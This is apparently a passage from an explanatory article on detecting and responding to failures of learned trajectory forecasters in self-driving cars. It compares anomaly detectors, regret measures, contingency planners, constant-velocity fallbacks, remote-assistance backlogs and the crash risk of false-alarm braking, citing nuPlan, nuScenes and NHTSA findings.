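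The detector can still keep both false alarms and misses low, because the bounds describe the worst case, in which the real cost is at the edge of the top 10 per cent. With $n = 0$, a cost in the middle of the distribution triggers a false alarm about one time in a million. The detector misses a cost at the edge of the top 1 per cent only 18 per cent of the time.

The bounds account only for sampling error, not for errors in the forecaster's distribution, and an anomaly in this sense need not be a forecasting failure. Even with a perfect forecaster, the real cost falls in the top 10 per cent of the distribution one time in ten and exceeds all 20 samples one time in 21. If the detector raises an alarm whenever the real cost exceeds all 20 samples, 40 independent checks, such as ten road users at four time steps, have an 86 per cent chance of producing at least one alarm.

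A forecaster that spreads its predictions widely causes the opposite problem. If its samples already include some futures with a very high planning cost, a dangerous turn doesn't stand out. Farid and colleagues found that their detector missed some forecasts that were wrong but widely spread. Its false alarms tended to come from narrow forecasts for road users very close to the vehicle.

### Tests on nuPlan and nuScenes

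Farid and colleagues ran the forecaster Trajectron++ on 260 nuPlan driving scenarios. They inspected plots of 2,568 forecast periods, without looking at the planning costs, and labelled 3.5 per cent as failures that mattered to the vehicle. The table compares their detector with five others, each at its best threshold.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
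| Ranked cost | 94.6% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Partial degradation test | 93.2% | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform degradation test | 91.2% | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | 86.4% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Reachability | 86.2% | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Likelihood of the real position | 69.3% | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The two degradation tests use the same planning costs as the ranked cost but a different statistical rule. They come within 3.4 points of it, so most of the ranked cost's lead over the likelihood score probably comes from the planning costs rather than the statistical rule. The reachability detector raises an alarm whenever the other driver could cause a collision on purpose, which explains its many false alarms. Even for the ranked cost, only about 28 per cent of alarms would be correct at this failure rate.

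Those thresholds depend on the labels. Farid and colleagues also set the detector using the bounds alone, counting the top 5 per cent of costs as anomalous. The version designed to keep false alarms below 5 per cent had a false alarm rate of 3.4 per cent but missed 29 per cent of failures. The version designed to keep misses below 5 per cent missed 14 per cent, because human judgements of failure didn't match the top 5 per cent of costs. The best threshold corresponded to roughly the top 35 per cent, which a developer couldn't have known without labels.

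In nuPlan and nuScenes recordings of human driving without collisions, the two versions flagged 5.4 and 6.4 per cent of the forecast periods, compared with 17.4 per cent for time to collision and 58.5 per cent for likelihood. In one flagged scene, the forecaster predicted that a pedestrian at a crossing would stand still, but the pedestrian moved quickly towards the vehicle.

### Measuring regret

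Ranked costs don't reveal every forecast error that harms the plan. If the vehicle brakes for a car that never cuts in, the real cost may turn out lower than the forecast one, and the detector stays silent. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, instead measure how much better the vehicle could have done had it known what the others would do. With $R$ as the reward, $h$ as the real behaviour of the other road users and $\hat a$ as the plan the vehicle followed, its regret is

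$$\text{Regret} = \max_a R(a, h) - R(\hat a, h).$$

A forecast error, however large, causes regret only if it leads the vehicle to make a worse choice, such as stopping when driving on would have been better.

Rewards are hard to compare between scenes. In one simulated scene, the forecaster expected a stopped truck to move off, and the vehicle changed lanes and crashed. In another, the vehicle swerved hard at a junction to avoid traffic. The regrets were almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert each plan's reward into a probability,

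$$P(a) = \frac{e^{R(a, h)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{R(a', h)}},$$

and subtract probabilities instead of rewards. The crash then has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. This version also works for planners that assign probabilities to plans but have no reward function.

Converting rewards to probabilities makes regret depend on the number of good plans. If the only two plans have rewards of 0 and −11 and the vehicle chooses the worse one, the regret is almost 1. If there are three plans at 0 instead of one, each gets a probability of one third and the regret falls to 0.33, although choosing the plan at −11 still loses the same reward.

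Nakamura and colleagues tested the measure on 96 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each, using a forecaster trained on nuScenes. The 20 scenes with the highest regret and the 20 with the highest ADE overlapped by only 35 per cent. One scene had a high ADE mainly because the forecaster kept predicting that a faraway car would change lanes. The reward and probability versions of regret shared 95 per cent of their scenes, so the conversion changed little.

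Farid and colleagues' detector flagged all 96 scenes. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from those in nuScenes that the forecast costs no longer resembled the real ones. The number of checks in a 20-second scene may also have contributed. Either way, a detector that uses the forecaster's own distribution as its reference can fail to separate harmful errors from harmless ones when the traffic shifts.

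Regret does not need that reference because it uses recorded behaviour, but it assumes that the other road users would have behaved the same way if the vehicle had chosen another plan. It also requires a recording of what happened next, and Nakamura and colleagues compute it only after the drive.

### Warning before the cost rises

Both methods ignore harmless shift, which a novelty detector may flag. But a novelty detector can respond to an unfamiliar junction before anyone has made a dangerous move there, while the ranked cost rises only once another road user departs from the forecast. A car that starts to accelerate sideways at 2 metres per second squared has moved 25 centimetres after half a second and one metre after a second, by which time a vehicle at 15 metres per second has travelled 15 metres.

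Xiong and colleagues try to warn earlier with RiskMonitor, a small network that predicts whether the current plan will lead to a collision in the next three seconds. It works with end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data directly into a plan while also forecasting the paths of other road users. The better version of RiskMonitor uses the planner's internal features and the forecast paths relative to the plan. On nuScenes, its AUROC was 90 to 91 per cent for four planners.

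RiskMonitor learns from plans that would have collided with recorded road users, so it needs examples of failure. Xiong and colleagues also warn that it may generalise poorly to unfamiliar scenes, because they found that the planners' features contain patterns specific to individual recordings.

### Responding with a more cautious plan

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can do something better than follow its original plan. Robust imitative planning chooses a single plan cautiously. A contingency planner instead prepares a plan for each of several forecast paths. The plans share the same first steps, so the vehicle can wait to see which path is right.

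*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) compared a contingency planner with one that uses only the most likely predicted path, in 50 interactive nuPlan scenes. Across six learned forecasters, the contingency planner reduced the collision rate from 10–16 per cent to 2–8 per cent, while average speed fell from about 9.3 to 8.2 metres per second. The recorded road users did not react to the vehicle, and a single collision changes a rate by 2 percentage points, but the collision rate fell with every forecaster.

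This planner drives cautiously all the time. A detector could in principle switch it on only when needed and recover some of the lost speed, but Bouzidi and colleagues didn't test that. A contingency planner also prepares only for paths that the forecaster returns, so it has no branch for a turn missing from the forecast.

A response milder than an emergency stop works only if the planner has time to act on it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) combines a learned driving system with a simpler safety layer that can send verified constraints to the planner. In nuPlan, the vehicle finished 29 of 39 runs because the constraints sometimes arrived early enough for it to adjust its path without an emergency stop. In a similar test in the CARLA simulator, all runs ended early because the planner replanned too late or not at all.

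### Switching to a simpler forecaster

When a learned forecaster fails badly, assuming that each car keeps its current velocity may be more accurate. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) train a network, the router, to choose between the two forecasts. While training the forecaster MTR, they compare each of its forecasts with the constant-velocity one and train the router to score the more accurate one higher. Because MTR forecasts poorly early in training, the router's training data includes many bad forecasts even though all the scenes are familiar.

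The table gives minADE in metres when MTR and the router train on one dataset and forecast in another.

| Forecaster | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR alone | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Choice by ensemble variance | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Choice by learned router | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Switching to constant velocity whenever a detector flags a new dataset would halve the error in one direction of transfer between datasets and raise it by 31 per cent in the other. The vehicle therefore needs a way to pick the better forecast in each scene, as well as a way to detect unfamiliar scenes. The learned router picks better than the variance of three MTR models does, but its error is still six to seven times that of a forecaster trained on the right dataset. On familiar scenes, it does slightly worse than MTR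 alone.

The benefit may also be smaller when the datasets share a format. MTR had a minFDE of 12.9 metres in the transfer from Waymo to Argoverse. Feng and colleagues found an error of at most 3.6 metres for a similar transfer after unifying the formats, though they used a different version of Argoverse. Bouzidi and colleagues trained forecasters on four datasets together and tested them on a fifth, nuPlan. The learned forecasters had a minADE of 0.57 to 1.05 metres, compared with 1.85 metres for a physics-based one that also returned six paths.

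In the nuPlan driving tests with the simple planner, physics-based forecasts matched the best learned ones on overall score, at 0.697 out of 1, but led to more collisions. With the contingency planner, they scored lowest, at 0.748, compared with 0.790 to 0.850 for the learned forecasters. A physics-based fallback is therefore more promising as a replacement for a forecast that has clearly failed than as a routine response to unfamiliar situations.

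The router needs forecasts from throughout the forecaster's training, so it isn't a post-hoc detector in the usual sense. A developer who hasn't saved intermediate versions of the forecaster would have to train it again.

### Asking for remote help

Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that self-driving vehicles generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure what to do. A blackout in San Francisco exposed the limits of this approach on 20 December 2025, when many traffic lights went out. Waymo's robotaxis treat dark lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

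According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Slow responses then added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, and later began an update to give the vehicles more context about power cuts. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

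A distribution shift can affect every car in a city at the same time, so their requests for help can cluster. Suppose 500 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes a person 30 seconds. That keeps about four people busy at any moment. If each car instead asks every five minutes, the company immediately needs at least 50 people.

### Stopping and the cost of false alarms

Xiong and colleagues tested whether braking on an alarm prevents collisions in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that builds dangerous situations from real recordings. The planner UniAD collided in 63.9 per cent of runs. When the vehicle braked to a stop on RiskMonitor's first alarm, the rate fell to 23.7 per cent. Braking helped most with stationary obstacles, where collisions fell from 36.6 to 0.6 per cent, and less with oncoming road users, where they fell from 85.2 to 55.6 per cent.

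*Dual Stress* (2026) describes a similar test in simulated navigation, where full braking from the alarm onwards prevented 82 of 85 collisions. The test had no control runs with braking at other times, so braking early without the alarm might also have prevented some of those collisions. NeuroNCAP contains only dangerous scenarios, so it can't be used to measure how often RiskMonitor would stop a car unnecessarily.

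On nuScenes, RiskMonitor missed about half of the periods in which the plan led to a collision when Xiong and colleagues allowed one false alarm every two minutes. It detected 71 to 84 per cent of them when they allowed one every 30 seconds. Their 50 minutes of test driving were too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm per hour, and they don't claim that the monitor is ready for use on the road.

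Needless braking is dangerous when someone follows closely. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise robotaxis, and its *ODI Resume* (2024) links hard braking to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist. The count includes justified braking. If every false alarm caused a hard stop with the same average risk, one false alarm every two minutes would lead to a crash about every 25 hours of driving. This estimate is rough, but it shows why such a rate is unacceptable.

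Cruise recalled the software in August 2024. According to the recall notice published by NHTSA, one cause of the unexpected braking was that the system could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle or cyclist approaching from behind. Forecast errors can therefore cause braking, which another system might use as a response to such errors. NHTSA also reviewed cases in which Cruise vehicles had stopped and remained stopped. None led to a crash or injury, but the regulator concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the vehicle stops and whether others can see it.

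Some systems treat the emergency stop as a last resort. *Mosaic* (2026) checks one plan from a learned planner and one from a rule-based planner, and stops only if both fail. It then brakes at 8 metres per second squared instead of the usual 4.05, which shortens the stopping distance at 15 metres per second from 28 to 14 metres but gives a driver following the vehicle less room to react. *AutoAgent0* (2026) also brakes when no plan passes its checks, and neither system requires the stop itself to pass.

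A more accurate safety layer can reduce unnecessary stops. In *Synergistic Simplex*, the safety layer used lane information from the learned system to recognise that some falsely detected obstacles were outside the vehicle's lane. The vehicle then often released the throttle instead of making an emergency stop. For robots in general, *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting how often each fallback occurs alongside the collision rate, because a robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly isn't useful.

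### Saving scenes for retraining

A false alarm that only causes a recording to be saved wastes storage and perhaps a reviewer's time, so a developer can set a lower threshold for saving recordings than for braking. Nakamura and colleagues tested how useful scenes chosen by regret are for retraining. They held back 20 of their 96 scenes for testing and retrained the forecaster's last layers on different selections from the other 76. The table gives average results on the three high-regret test scenes.

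| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | 0.019 |
| 20 at random | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | 0.016 |
| All 76 | 1.2 | 0.013 |

The high-regret scenes cut collision cost by 65 per cent, much more than the random ones did, but both selections reduced regret by the same amount. Using all 76 scenes worked best. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only three difficult test scenes. Nakamura and colleagues also suggest adding an anomaly detector, because their regret estimates may be poor for interactions far outside a generative planner's training data.

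Waymo similarly separates checks during driving from selection afterwards. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate validation layer in the car that checks the paths produced by its learned model. Another system, the Critic, searches driving logs for poor decisions, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. Waymo gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either system, so outsiders can't compare them with the detectors in the research literature.
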